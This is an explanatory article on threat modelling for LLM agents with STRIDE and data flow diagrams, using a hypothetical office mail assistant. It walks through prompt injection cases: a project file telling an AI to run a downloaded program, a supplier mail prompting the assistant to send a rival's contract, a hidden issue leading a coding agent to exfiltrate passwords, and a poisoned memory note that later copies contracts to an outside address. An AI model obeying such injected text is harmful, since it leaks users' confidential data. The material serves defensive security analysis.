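# Threat modelling for LLM-based agents: representing planners, memory and identity in security diagrams

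## Data flow diagrams, STRIDE and the parts of an LLM agent

Threat modelling is the practice of working out, usually from a drawing, how an attacker could misuse a system and what its builders should do about it. The resulting threat model describes the system, what can go wrong with it and the response to each problem. Microsoft wrote down its first method in 1999. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) still call STRIDE, the checklist that came out of that work, the field's de facto baseline.

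These methods were developed for programs in which a programmer had written every step in advance. In an LLM agent, a large language model (LLM) picks the next step while the system is running. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop and lets it call tools and read and write memory.

The word "threat" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In *The threats to our products*, the Microsoft memo that introduced STRIDE, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) use it for any event, malicious or not, that could have an undesirable effect on a system's resources. They distinguish it from a vulnerability, the flaw that makes the event possible, and from an attack, what an intruder does to exploit the flaw. For example, the possibility that a stranger could read the payroll file is a threat, a missing access check is a vulnerability, and fetching the file is an attack.

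### The four questions

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises threat modelling around four questions. The first is "What are we working on?", which a team normally answers with a sketch. The second is "What can go wrong?", which checklists such as STRIDE help answer. The third, asked about each problem, is "What are we going to do about it?" Shostack's options include fixing the problem, removing the risky feature, transferring the risk to someone else and accepting it. The last question is "Did we do a good job?"

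Shostack settled the wording of the questions between 2006 and 2014, and he is particular about it. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) words the first question as "What are we building?", which Shostack thinks pushes a team into analysing everything it has ever built when it should look at the part it is changing now. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* softens the last question to refer to a "good enough" job. Shostack accepts that this helps beginners, but he finds it hard to tell what would be good enough.

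That last question has always had the weakest answers. A team can check that it has a diagram, found some threats and filed them as bugs, but these checks don't show how many threats it missed. In *Threat Modeling*, a magazine article explaining STRIDE to outside developers, Hernan, Lambert and two other Microsoft security staff admitted that nobody had a well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. Fourteen years later, Yskout and colleagues still listed validated measures as an open research problem.

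They also describe 20 threat modelling projects that Toreon, a Belgian consultancy, carried out for nine customers between 2014 and 2019. Each began with a meeting to agree the scope, followed by a session in which the participants drew the system, typically as a draft data flow diagram on a whiteboard. An expert tidied the drawing afterwards, and a second session used it to look for threats. The experts spent about 69 hours on an average project. In the one project with a detailed breakdown, drawing and checking the model took 15 of their 45 hours, and finding and analysing threats took 16. This is one firm's practice, and two of the authors' institutions had a stake in the collaboration, but it shows how much the search for threats depends on the drawing.

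### The symbols

A data flow diagram (DFD) shows where data sits in a system and where it travels. The notation dates from the 1970s and predates threat modelling. Shostack notes that teams can also answer the first question with other drawings, such as state machines or message sequence diagrams. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Systems*, a textbook chapter on drawing systems for security analysis, DFD shapes have no official standard, so the ones described here are conventions.

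An external entity, drawn as a rectangle, is a person or system outside the team's control. A process, drawn as a circle, is running software, which Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, defines as "Code". A data store, drawn as two parallel lines, is data at rest in a file or database. A data flow, drawn as an arrow, is data moving between two of the other elements, whether over a network or through a function call. When data travels both ways, the older practice is to draw two arrows. This is useful because the two directions often carry different things and need different protection.

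Security teams added a fifth symbol, the trust boundary, which is a dotted line or box. It marks where data or requests pass between parties or components that trust each other to different degrees. Hernan and colleagues call it the most subjective of the symbols, and definitions vary. In Shostack's 2008 definition, the two sides of the line run at different privilege levels. In the O'Reilly chapter's definition, everything inside the line trusts everything else there equally. The chapter recommends a note on the arrow instead of a trust boundary where A trusts B but B does not trust A. This restriction matters for agents because a company may give a model provider its confidential mail and still have good reason not to act on the model's output without checking it.

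Hernan and colleagues also give rules for checking a diagram. Data should not appear from nowhere or end up in a store that nobody reads, and it needs a process to get from a person to a disk. Similar elements inside one boundary can be merged. Their own first diagram, of a system that collects sales figures, broke the first rule. It showed figures going into a database but nobody reading them, because the customer had not thought to mention the readers, who still belonged in the threat model.

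A DFD doesn't show the order of events. Its arrows show that a client and a server exchange data, but not which sends data first or which steps must come before others. The O'Reilly chapter recommends adding a sequence diagram to show this order, and notes that some flaws are visible only there.

### STRIDE and its table

STRIDE is an acronym for six kinds of threat. Each is the failure of a property that a secure system should have. The definitions below follow Shostack's *STRIDE chart* (2007), with examples from an office mail system.

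| Threat | Property that fails | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (S) | Authentication | Pretending to be someone or something else | A stranger sends mail under a colleague's address |
| Tampering (T) | Integrity | Changing data or code without permission | Someone alters a mail on its way across the network |
| Repudiation (R) | Non-repudiation | Denying an action afterwards | An employee claims never to have sent a mail |
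| Information disclosure (I) | Confidentiality | Exposing information to people with no right to it | An outsider reads the mailbox |
| Denial of service (D) | Availability | Making the service slow or unusable | Junk fills the mailbox until it accepts no more mail |
| Elevation of privilege (E) | Authorisation | Gaining abilities without proper permission | An ordinary user acquires an administrator's rights |

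Microsoft used to ask its developers to brainstorm threats and found that they did better with some structure. It settled on STRIDE per element, in which a table matches each type of diagram element to the relevant categories among the six. The analyst goes through the diagram one element at a time and considers only the categories listed for that type.

| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
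| External entity | yes | | yes | | | |
| Process | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Data store | | yes | logs only | yes | yes | |
| Data flow | | yes | | yes | yes | |

An attacker can read, change or block what travels along an arrow, but the arrow has no identity to fake and no privileges to raise. An external entity is beyond the team's control, so the useful questions are whether it is who it claims to be and whether it could later deny what it did. A process has an identity, data in memory and permissions, so all six STRIDE threats apply. Stores that hold logs are also subject to repudiation, because someone who can delete a log can deny the actions it recorded.

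In the sales example, the arrow from the salespeople's laptops to the collection server raises three questions. Could someone change the figures as they cross the internet? Could a competitor read them? Could someone block the server on the last day of the quarter? A more detailed checklist for tampering includes whether the server would notice a valid message arriving twice. This check reveals that a salesperson could submit the same sales twice to win a holiday, a simple attack that Hernan and colleagues say had not come up in the discussion until then. They report that in nearly every case at Microsoft, the method found a design problem that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, but they don't compare it with any other method.

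Shostack explains that the table comes from an unpublished analysis of recorded software vulnerabilities by two Microsoft engineers, Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard, and that it concentrates on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates. He does not claim that it applies universally, and he invites other organisations to extend or replace it. An empty cell therefore means that Microsoft had rarely seen that threat in that place, though it could still occur.

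Another limit is that the method examines elements one at a time. Hernan and colleagues concede that parts that are each safe from spoofing may not be safe once connected, and that threats often appear only when systems are combined.

### The parts of an agent

The *model* takes in text and produces text. It cannot send an email or open a file. The *harness* is the ordinary code around the model that builds its input, runs the tool calls specified in its output, and stores the results. *Tools* are the functions the harness makes available, such as fetching a web page or running a program. The *context* is all the text the model receives in one call, which normally includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, the results of earlier tool calls and any memory the harness has retrieved. *Persistent memory* is stored text that remains after a session ends and can enter the context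 of later sessions.

The *planner* is the part that chooses the next action. In most agents, the model does this when the harness calls it, so "planner" describes a role and need not be a separate piece of software. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways to attack agents, allows for other arrangements, including a separate planner that follows a fixed policy. It uses "orchestrator" for roughly what we call the harness here.

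The loop starts when the harness assembles a context and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request to run a tool with certain inputs. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This continues until the task is finished, a budget runs out or the model refuses to go on. The model's output, rather than a programmer's code, determines which tool is requested next. The harness can still fix which tools exist and which requests it will carry out.

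Every tool result thus becomes input to the next decision, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text in the model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the model and indirect when the text arrives through content such as an email or web page. Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant asked to set up a popular software project on the user's machine. An attacker has added a line to the project's description file telling any AI that reads it to download and run a program. When the assistant reads the file, the line enters the context without the user ever seeing it, and the model may respond by calling the tool that runs commands.

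The underlying problem is that the model receives instructions and data as a single body of text. Developers can label the two and filter incoming text, measures that Dehghantanha considers helpful but not yet reliable. The survey advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction it receives, and to check its output before acting on it, as they would check code from an untrusted source.

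### The mail assistant

A hypothetical office mail assistant is small enough to draw completely. It reads and sends mail for an employee, fetches web pages and keeps persistent memory. Its diagram has three external entities: the user, an outside correspondent and a website. The four processes are the harness, a hosted model that runs on a provider's computers, a mail tool and a web tool. The two data stores are the mailbox and the persistent memory. Eight pairs of arrows connect these elements.

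| Pair | One direction | Other direction | Crosses the company boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and harness | Requests | Answers | yes |
| Harness and model | Context | Answers and tool requests | yes |
| Harness and mail tool | Commands to search, read or send | Mail text and results | no |
| Harness and web tool | Addresses to fetch | Page text | no |
| Harness and persistent memory | Notes to save | Saved notes | no |
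| Mail tool and mailbox | Mail to store, searches | Stored mail | no |
| Mail tool and correspondent | Outgoing mail | Incoming mail | yes |
| Web tool and website | Page requests | Pages | yes |

The diagram has 16 data flows. Its only trust boundary, the company boundary, encloses everything except the three external entities and the model, so 8 of the flows cross it. The user is an employee but is outside the boundary because it encloses only software and data that the company runs.

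The model could be drawn as an external entity instead of a process. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements*, a table in its training material, gives third-party programming interfaces as an example of an external entity, and a hosted model would fit that description. Drawing the model as a process means checking it against all six STRIDE categories instead of two, which seems right for the component that decides what the assistant does.

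The per-element table gives 84 questions: 3 × 2 = 6 for the external entities, 4 × 6 = 24 for the processes, 2 × 3 = 6 for the data stores and 16 × 3 = 48 for the data flows. (If the company relied on the sent-mail folder as its record of who sent what, the mailbox would count as a log and the total would be 85.) More than half of the questions concern data flows, and 24 of those concern flows that cross the boundary, where Hernan and colleagues advise spending the most effort.

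The assistant has 25 elements, near the low end of the 10 to 150 that Shostack gives as typical. Real systems of this kind are larger. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied a commercial one that reads customers' mail and writes market reports. It has 10 processes (three of them assisted by language models), 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities, so the same arithmetic gives 166 questions.

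### A genuine mail with instructions in it

Suppose a supplier sends the company an email from its own address. Halfway down is an instruction for any assistant reading it to find the latest contract with a rival supplier and send it in reply. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The mail tool fetches the message, the harness puts it into the context, and the model returns a request to search for the contract and then another to send it. The harness carries out both because searching and sending are among the assistant's intended functions.

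This mail does not fit under spoofing, where Kohnfelder and Garg list forged mail, because the supplier is who it claims to be and a check of the sender's identity would succeed. Tampering with the incoming flow or the mailbox does not fit either, because every word is as the supplier wrote it and a digital signature would confirm that.

Information disclosure on the outgoing flow is a closer match, since a confidential contract does leave the company. But an analyst will usually think of eavesdropping there, and the standard remedy for that is encryption, which would not stop the supplier from reading the contract.

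Elevation of privilege is the closest STRIDE category. Shostack's 2007 definition covers anyone who gains capabilities without proper authorisation, and the supplier has gained the use of the company's mail tool. The 1999 memo also lists running untrusted data as code inside a trusted process, but it is referring to native code, such as code injected through a buffer overflow. Here the harness runs exactly the program its developers wrote, and the model has no account or permissions of its own to elevate. An analyst who already knows about prompt injection could still record it under this heading, or under tampering if the injected text made the assistant delete mail. The memo's definition of tampering includes causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly. However, an analyst who had never heard of prompt injection could answer all 84 questions carefully and still miss it.

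Researchers disagree about how much has to change. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) calls for a new or adapted method for systems that contain language models, but keeps the DFD. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* holds that such systems break traditional practice's assumption of predictable code paths. Others have written longer lists of threats. The difficulty is that the diagram and table do not show whether a component can turn a sentence in a mail into a command. If the hosted model were replaced with a hosted program that sorts mail by fixed rules and cannot do this, the supplier's trick would no longer work, but the diagram would have the same 25 elements and the table would produce the same 84 questions.

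## Drawing the planner as a process

A DFD can represent an agent even though programmers have not fixed the agent's behaviour in advance, so a limit of the notation does not seem to explain this gap. According to Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a generative model can produce different outputs from the same input, so teams have to consider a range of likely behaviour, including rare but severe failures, instead of one expected path. Teams can still draw the agent, because a DFD does not have to show the expected path.

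### What a process symbol means

In the mail assistant's diagram, arrows run to and from the circle for the mail tool, showing that data can pass between the tool and the harness, the mailbox and the outside correspondent. The circle shows only that some software is there, and that software could use any algorithm. Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020), in *Security Threat Modeling*, describe a DFD's purpose as specifying which processes act on which data and where the system stores it. They count the DFD's independence from any particular technology as a strength.

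Analysts have long used these symbols for unpredictable things, such as human users and database servers. A database server's actions depend on the text of the queries it receives. Sion and colleagues include one in their example, a hospital system that copies patients' records to a cloud service, and drawing it as a circle is correct even though the designers cannot know which queries will arrive. Randomness does not change the diagram either, because a model that answers the same question differently on two days has the same connections on both.

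In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) writes that DFDs "don't even require extension" to include language models or MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. His example is a product that runs a model downloaded from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The model appears as an ordinary component next to the product's front end. He adds a list of threats to use on the components around the model, and still uses STRIDE for the whole system. Of his four questions, teams can already answer "What are we working on?" with the diagram, and they need new help only with "What can go wrong?" Jedrzejewski and colleagues also use only DFDs.

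### Sixteen influences on two arrows

The mail assistant's planner is a harder case than Shostack's example. Text can enter the model's context from four sources: the user's request, a mail, a web page and a memory entry. The planner can produce four effects: a reply to the user, a sent mail, a web request and a memory write. Any source can influence any effect, so there are 16 source-effect pairs.

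| Source of the text | Reply to the user | Sent mail | Web request | Memory write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | The user asks when a meeting starts | The user dictates a message | The user asks for a page | The user gives a deadline to remember |
| Mail | A false claim in a mail turns up in the summary | The supplier gets its rival's contract | The assistant opens a link that tells the sender someone read the mail | A fraudster's bank details become a saved note |
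| Web page | A page's sales talk becomes the assistant's advice | Hidden text on a page causes a mail to a stranger | A page supplies the address that the assistant fetches next | An instruction on a page becomes a saved note |
| Memory entry | A saved preference sets the language of the answer | A saved signature goes out with a mail | A saved link determines which site the assistant checks | An old mistake passes into a new note |

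All 16 pairs pass through the same two arrows. One carries the context from the harness to the model, and the other carries answers and tool requests back. An analyst who applies the STRIDE table gets three questions for each arrow, about tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, but none about which source influenced which effect. The arrows would look the same around the fixed-rule mail sorter, even though a message there could influence only the folder it ends up in.

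The team could replace the context arrow with four, one for each source, and the output arrow with another four. All eight would still meet in one circle, so a reader would see what goes in and what comes out but not which inputs affect which outputs. For ordinary software, the next step would be decomposition, in which the analyst splits a process into subprocesses and draws the flows between them. Sion and colleagues list this among the strengths of DFDs. An analyst who decomposed the mail tool could show, for example, that text from a search never reaches the code that sends mail.

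The model has no such parts to draw, because its developers cannot identify a component that handles only mail. But they can build the assistant around two model calls that receive different contexts. Each call would then have its own circle with fewer pairs.

The commercial mail-processing system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues drew as a plain DFD has roughly that shape. They analysed four of its processes in detail. One takes in email attachments and outputs a processing status and some information about the attachment, so one input can influence two outputs. Multiplying inputs by outputs for each of the four processes gives seven pairs in total. An attachment could still contain an injected instruction, but the arrows already show nearly everything the instruction could affect directly. Shostack's claim is most convincing for a system like this one.

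For the mail assistant, even a complete list of pairs is not enough to separate attacks from normal use. The pair from mail to sent mail covers the supplier's trick, but it also covers every ordinary reply to a customer's question, so banning it would stop the assistant from answering mail. The incoming mail may supply facts for the reply, but it should not determine who receives the reply or what is sent with it. The text acts as data in the first role and as an instruction in the second, and a DFD has no mark for the difference. Labels on the data, which a later section covers, are one way to decide which pairs to allow.

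### One diagram for every plan

Timing also matters, because the supplier's text cannot have influenced a mail that the assistant sent before reading anything from the supplier. A team can show the order of events in an ordinary program with a sequence diagram, but an agent's order is not decided until it runs.

There are too many possible orders of actions to draw in advance. The mail assistant has five possible actions: read mail, send mail, fetch a page, read memory and write memory. The reply to the user is not counted because it ends the run. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, and ten steps allow 9,765,625. These figures cover only the type of action, not which mail the assistant reads or whom it writes to.

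NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* sorts systems by this difficulty. A level 0 system makes a single model call, and a level 1 system makes several in a fixed order. At level 2 the model's output selects among branches at fixed points, but no branch loops back, so an analyst can still list every path. At level 3, which includes the mail assistant, the model runs in a loop, and its output determines when to call tools, revise the plan or stop. The loop makes the number of paths grow exponentially with the number of steps, and NVIDIA considers listing them in advance generally intractable.

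Critics of design-time diagrams draw a stronger conclusion from such facts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* argues that an agent's trust boundaries are dynamic because the model's behaviour at run time defines them. *Every Component Passed Review*, a set of slides from the 2026 TROOPERS security conference, warns agent developers that "the model decides what happens next, not you". It also objects that threat modelling by component often treats attacks as isolated events, whereas attackers run campaigns in which one step prepares the next.

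Nobody can draw the plan in advance, as they say, but a DFD never contained a plan, even for ordinary software. Its arrows show where data may go, and all 3,125 sequences use only the 16 data flows already in the mail assistant's diagram. (That there are also 16 source-effect pairs is a coincidence.) A longer run adds sequences but no new flows. A single diagram of all the permitted flows is therefore an over-approximation, which includes everything the assistant could do and some things it never will. This is usually the safer error for a security team, since it is better to examine a harmless flow than to overlook a harmful one.

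Drawing the planner as a process makes the analysis coarse, because an analyst working from the diagram alone has to assume that all 16 source-effect pairs are possible. NVIDIA reaches the same result for level 3 systems, where untrusted data can spread through the loop to any later component.

A team can still account for order without listing sequences. Of the 3,125 sequences, 821 include a step that sends mail at some point after a step that reads mail. The supplier's trick could work within a single run only in these sequences, and all of them are covered by a rule that once a run has read a mail, the harness requires the user's approval before it sends anything. NVIDIA recommends controls of this kind for level 3 systems. To apply the rule, the harness only has to record what the run has already read, not predict the model's next step.

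### What keeps a missing arrow missing

The missing arrows are the most useful part of an over-approximation. For example, the mail assistant's diagram has no arrow from the web tool to the company's payroll server, and a reader will take this to mean that the assistant cannot fetch payroll data.

In a diagram of an ordinary program, a missing arrow is usually accurate because no programmer wrote code for that data flow. An agent's tools are more general. If the web tool accepts any address, the model can request a page from the payroll server on the company's internal network, and the tool will fetch it. Leaving out that arrow is accurate only if something outside the model, such as the web tool or the network, blocks requests to internal addresses. An instruction in the context never to visit the payroll server doesn't enforce this, because the supplier's text enters the same context and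 the model may follow that text instead.

Enforcement also helps to settle the argument about dynamic boundaries. A network rule that blocks internal addresses applies whatever the model outputs, so the boundary it creates is fixed. Only the set of texts that may have influenced the next request changes during a run. But if nothing except the model's good behaviour separates the web tool from the payroll server, the Cloud Security Alliance's description is accurate and the dotted line on the diagram is misleading.

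*TGMS* (2026), a system for storing and querying graph data, shows one way to place enforcement outside the model. The model writes a plan, and a verifier made of ordinary deterministic code admits or rejects it before anything runs. The model later reports an answer, and a second check compares it with the evidence recorded while the plan was running.

*GraphFlow* (2026) restricts the plan itself. The agent selects an approved workflow diagram, fills in its parameters and launches it, and the software executes the diagram as drawn. The agent can also propose changes to a diagram, but they must pass mechanical checks before entering the library. If the mail assistant worked this way, an approved workflow for summarising the morning's mail would contain no step that sends mail. If the model picked that workflow before it read the supplier's message, the message could not cause a contract to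 leave the company. The model would still fill in the parameters, so it could supply the wrong recipient in a workflow that does send mail.

Every enforced diagram has that limit, because an attack may need only permitted arrows. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a developer asks a coding agent to summarise the issues recently reported on a project. One issue contains hidden instructions. The agent reads a file of passwords, sends it to an outside address and deletes the project's history. It runs with the developer's privileges, so each step is an ordinary action, and the logs show only legitimate-looking tool calls.

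Chen and colleagues conclude that no static analysis or limited set of tests can rule out unsafe behaviour when an agent meets new inputs. That seems right for behaviour within the permitted flows, but it is too broad for behaviour that would need a flow the system blocks. If the mail assistant's account has no permission to delete mail, no message can make the assistant delete it, and an analyst can establish this before the first run.

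### Where published diagrams put the model

Authors who agree that the model belongs on the diagram represent it in different ways. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025), in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, drew a health assistant with 5 external entities, 7 processes, 4 data stores and 33 data flows. They considered making the model a data store but decided against it because the model actively processes users' questions. Treating it as a data store would also have excluded spoofing and elevation of privilege, two STRIDE categories they wanted to check. They gave the model its own trust boundary, one of eight on the diagram.

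Their assistant also has a task planner, which works out a strategy with the model's help, and a task executor, which carries it out. Both sit inside another boundary, whose components trust each other. An injected instruction in a plan therefore crosses a boundary between the model and the planner, but not between the planner and the executor. A check placed at a boundary would have to catch the instruction before the planner turns the model's text into tasks.

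Nagaraja and Bahsi recorded prompt injection as tampering in two places: the model and the flow from the user to the web application. They identified their threats mainly from catalogues of known attacks on AI systems and used the diagram to locate them. This is close to the division of labour Shostack recommends, but it also means that their study is weak evidence that the diagram alone would lead anyone to prompt injection.

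Nagaraja and Bahsi ran the model on the hospital system's own infrastructure. If they had called a provider's model over the internet, they would have drawn it as an external entity and looked mainly for spoofing and repudiation. Drawing the mail assistant's model that way would reduce the assistant's STRIDE questions from 84 to 80. Worse, it would drop the question about tampering with the model, and tampering is the heading under which Nagaraja and Bahsi recorded indirect prompt injection. An attacker's mail has the same influence on the model whoever hosts it, so hosting is a poor reason to stop asking about tampering.

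A teaching exercise by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, moves the emphasis to the tools. Students diagram a fictional Indian health platform with an agent that reads patients' records, books appointments and asks insurers to approve treatment. They draw the agent as a process, with a separate trust boundary between it and each tool it uses. Applied to the mail assistant, this would put boundaries between the harness and the mail and web tools, raising the number of flows that cross a boundary from 8 to 12. The four additional crossings include the command to send mail, where a check could stop the supplier's trick.

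After the usual STRIDE pass, the exercise also gives students two threats that exist only because of the agent, instead of relying on the diagram to reveal them. In one, a note in a patient's record contains an instruction for the agent to request insurance approvals for a list of patients. The exercise classifies this as elevation of privilege through an authorised tool.

Two of the newer designs seem to contradict each other. *TGMS* places the model outside the trust boundary and the verifier and database inside it. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, places the reasoning engine, context and memory inside a protected core. User instructions, web pages and tool outputs stay outside the core and are untrusted by default.

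Sion and colleagues help explain the conflict. They found that analysts use the trust boundary in three senses: to separate levels of trust or privilege, to record what an attacker can reach, and to show where software runs. In *TGMS* the line marks whose output the system accepts without a check. In *AgentKernel* it marks what the system must protect from outside text. Both can be right about the same agent, because a model needs protection from hostile input and the rest of the system needs protection from the model's output. The mail assistant's company boundary uses yet another sense, showing which parts the company runs, and a plain dotted line does not distinguish it from the other two.

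*Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, replies to Sion and colleagues by suggesting a fourth sense, in which the boundary shows that some control separates two principals (people or programs that act under their own identities). This sense suits agents well because a team that adopted it would have to name the control behind each boundary, such as *TGMS*'s verifier or a rule in the harness, and would notice when there was none.

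### Old faults and new ones

Some of the problems that critics blame on agents already existed in DFDs. In 2020, Sion and colleagues listed four shortcomings of the notation, none of which depends on language models. It has no precise security concepts, which is why the trust boundary has so many meanings. It describes data only with labels on arrows. It does not show what a system relies on from lower layers, such as the encryption that protects a network connection. It also does not show where each part runs. Their short position paper argues from an example and includes no experiment, so it does not measure how many threats analysts miss for these reasons.

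The second shortcoming is the closest to prompt injection. In the hospital diagram, a reader can't tell which data is sensitive, or whether the data a physician enters is the same data that later goes to the cloud. The arrow for a database query looks like any other, although the server will execute the query. Sion and colleagues give two examples of attacks that come from treating untrusted data as code: SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form, and EFAIL, an attack on encrypted email published in 2018. Shostack likewise describes prompt injection as input confused with code.

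A programmer can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, and after that, leaving the risk off the diagram does little harm. Nobody has an equivalent fix for language models, and Shostack calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable". The process that the circle represents therefore stays vulnerable, and people reading the diagram need to know that.

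The problem of dependence on lower layers also gets worse. A team may rely on the model's training to make it ignore instructions in mail. This reliance is at least as important as the hospital's reliance on encryption, and a DFD shows neither.

Other complaints about agents need no new notation. Microsoft wants teams to treat prompt assembly as its own security boundary, because unexamined trust builds up as software retrieves, transforms and reuses context. In the mail assistant, all of this happens inside the harness. Unlike the model, the harness is ordinary code, so an analyst can split its circle into separate parts for building the context, checking tool requests and running them. The standard symbols can also show where a check is missing.

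*Threat Model Thursday* objects to Sion and colleagues' question of whether DFDs are "enough", because no single definition of enough suits every organisation. For agents, a plain DFD is enough to list the components and find where checks could go, but not to show whether a stranger's mail can cause a contract to leave the company.

Written notes may supply part of what is missing. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite research by Mbaka and others suggesting that written descriptions of a system and its threats are sometimes more useful than the DFD for judging how complete an analysis is. Even without separate symbols for models and agents, a team could put the table of 16 pairs next to its diagram, mark the pairs it means to allow and name the check that blocks each of the others. Any pair that is neither marked as allowed nor blocked by a named check would be a finding.

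## Drawing persistent memory as a data store

In the table of 16 pairs, a team might reasonably allow an incoming email to cause a memory write, so that the assistant can save a customer's new phone number. It might also allow a memory entry to influence a sent email, so that the assistant can use a saved signature. Together, the two permissions let a stranger's email influence a message the assistant sends weeks later, even if the team has put a check on the direct pair from incoming email to sent email.

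### How text gets into memory and back out

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, describe an agent with memory as a repeating cycle: it reads memory, plans, acts and writes to memory again. Their model has a function F that chooses the actions, a set of tools, a memory M, and two functions that update the memory and retrieve from it. If δ is a new piece of information and x is a later task, two steps connect them:

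M₁ = update(M₀, δ)

actions = F(x, retrieve(M₁, x))

The later actions can depend on δ even though the task x doesn't mention it.

The user can ask the agent to add something to memory, or the harness can have the model summarise a session and keep the summary. Some systems also save search results or recent habits for reuse. Summaries are riskier for the mail assistant because nobody requests a particular entry, and the model can include a phrase from a stranger's mail in what it saves.

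Even within a single session, an injected instruction is more likely to succeed the longer it stays in the context. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which injections succeeded in 61% of four-step tasks when they arrived in the first step, and in 15% when they arrived in the second. An injected instruction saved as a note remains even after the session closes and its context is cleared.

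When a new task arrives, the harness compares it with the stored entries, by wording or by meaning, selects a few, and puts them into the context, usually under a descriptive heading. In Xu and colleagues' test system, the heading describes the entry as the user's stored long-term preference.

The heading under which a stored sentence is recalled can give it more authority than it had when it arrived. The sentence first enters the context in a stranger's email, and a well-trained model may treat it as untrusted. When it comes back from memory, it appears as something the user wants. The model chooses its next tool call based on the whole context, so a stored sentence can change which tools it requests, in what order and with what inputs.

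### What the data store symbol leaves out

The two parallel lines for persistent memory show where the notes are, and the arrows show that only the harness reads and writes them. If the web tool also had an arrow to the memory, an analyst would want to know why.

The data store symbol doesn't show where an entry came from, because the harness writes every entry, whether the idea came from the user, an email or a web page. The symbol also doesn't show when an entry will take effect, which may be in the next session or in one several months later. A saved phone number and a saved rule about who receives contracts look the same on the diagram, although the rule can act as an instruction.

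The STRIDE table gives nine questions about this part of the mail assistant, three for the store and three for each of its two arrows. All nine can have satisfactory answers even if the memory already contains a false preference. Only the harness has write access, so no one can change the notes without permission. The arrows carry the notes unaltered, no outsider can read them, and the store is available when the assistant needs it.

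The false preference should have been recorded as tampering, but that category covers changes made without permission, and the assistant had permission to write the entry. The attacker in Xu and colleagues' threat model likewise has no access to the memory store and works only through text that the agent processes normally. An analyst who remembered the broader definition in the 1999 memo could still record the false preference as tampering.

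Spoofing may be a better description, since the note passes for the user's own wish. But the per-element table lists spoofing as a threat for the user and not for data stores, and the user is not being spoofed here because they really are the employee.

### From day 1 to day 8

On day 1, an outside correspondent sends the employee an email. The sender claims, among ordinary business, that the employee wants all contracts copied to an outside address for archiving. The employee asks the assistant to summarize the morning's email. The model returns the summary along with a request to save the archiving preference, and the harness saves it.

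On day 8, the employee opens a new session, pastes in a finished contract and asks the assistant to send it to a customer. The harness retrieves the note because it mentions contracts. The model then calls the mail tool, which sends the contract to the customer with a copy to the outside address. Nothing the employee types that day is harmful, and the assistant doesn't open any mail.

To draw this, the team makes two copies of the mail assistant's diagram, labelled day 1 and day 8, that share a single persistent memory. The mailbox also persists, but the second session never opens the old mail, so each copy can keep its own mailbox. Each copy has 25 elements, and because they share the memory, the drawing has 2 × 25 − 1 = 49.

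In the day-1 copy, the correspondent's text goes to the mail tool, into the mailbox and back, then through the harness to the model. The model's request to save a note goes to the harness, which writes the note to the shared memory. In the day-8 copy, the note goes from the memory through the harness to the model. The model's request to send mail goes through the harness to the mail tool and leaves the company. The path has 12 data flows, seven on day 1 and five on day 8.

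Drawing the second copy makes the path visible, but applying the STRIDE table doesn't identify it. The table now produces 2 × 84 − 3 = 165 questions, all of the same kinds as before. The company boundary doesn't help either, because the two arrows that join the sessions, one into the memory and one out of it, are both inside the boundary. An analyst who follows the usual advice to concentrate on flows that cross a boundary will look at these arrows last.

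Drawing a boundary around each session, with the memory outside both, would correct this. Both memory arrows would then cross a boundary, and the team would have to name the control at each crossing. Xu and colleagues describe the problem similarly, as untrusted content crossing the boundary of a single session.

The two-session drawing also shows a gap in the previous section's rule, which has the harness ask for approval before sending anything once a run has read a mail. The day-8 run has read no mail, so the rule doesn't apply. The team could extend it to runs that have received a memory entry. But if the harness retrieves notes at the start of every session, the employee would have to approve every mail, and the rule would cover all 2,101 of the five-step sequences that send mail, up from 821. To avoid this, the harness needs a record of which notes came from a mail.

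### How long an entry can wait

A false note does nothing until the harness retrieves it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of retrieval is 5% in each session and that the sessions are independent of one another. The chance that the harness never retrieves the note in 40 sessions is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

After 14 sessions, the chance is just over 50%. If notes expired after 10 sessions, it would be about 40%, so an expiry date would lower the risk but leave it substantial.

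The independence assumption matters because retrieval depends on what the user is working on. If half of the employees never handle contracts, and the other half's assistants have a 10% chance of retrieving the note in each session, the average is still 5%. But the chance that a randomly chosen employee's assistant retrieves the note within 40 sessions falls to about 49%. For the employees who handle contracts, it is about 99%.

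A retrieved note causes harm only if the model acts on it. If the model did so one time in four, the chance of at least one harmful action in 40 independent sessions would be 1 − 0.9875⁴⁰, or about 40%. How often models act on such notes varies widely across the available experiments.

### Memory control flow attacks

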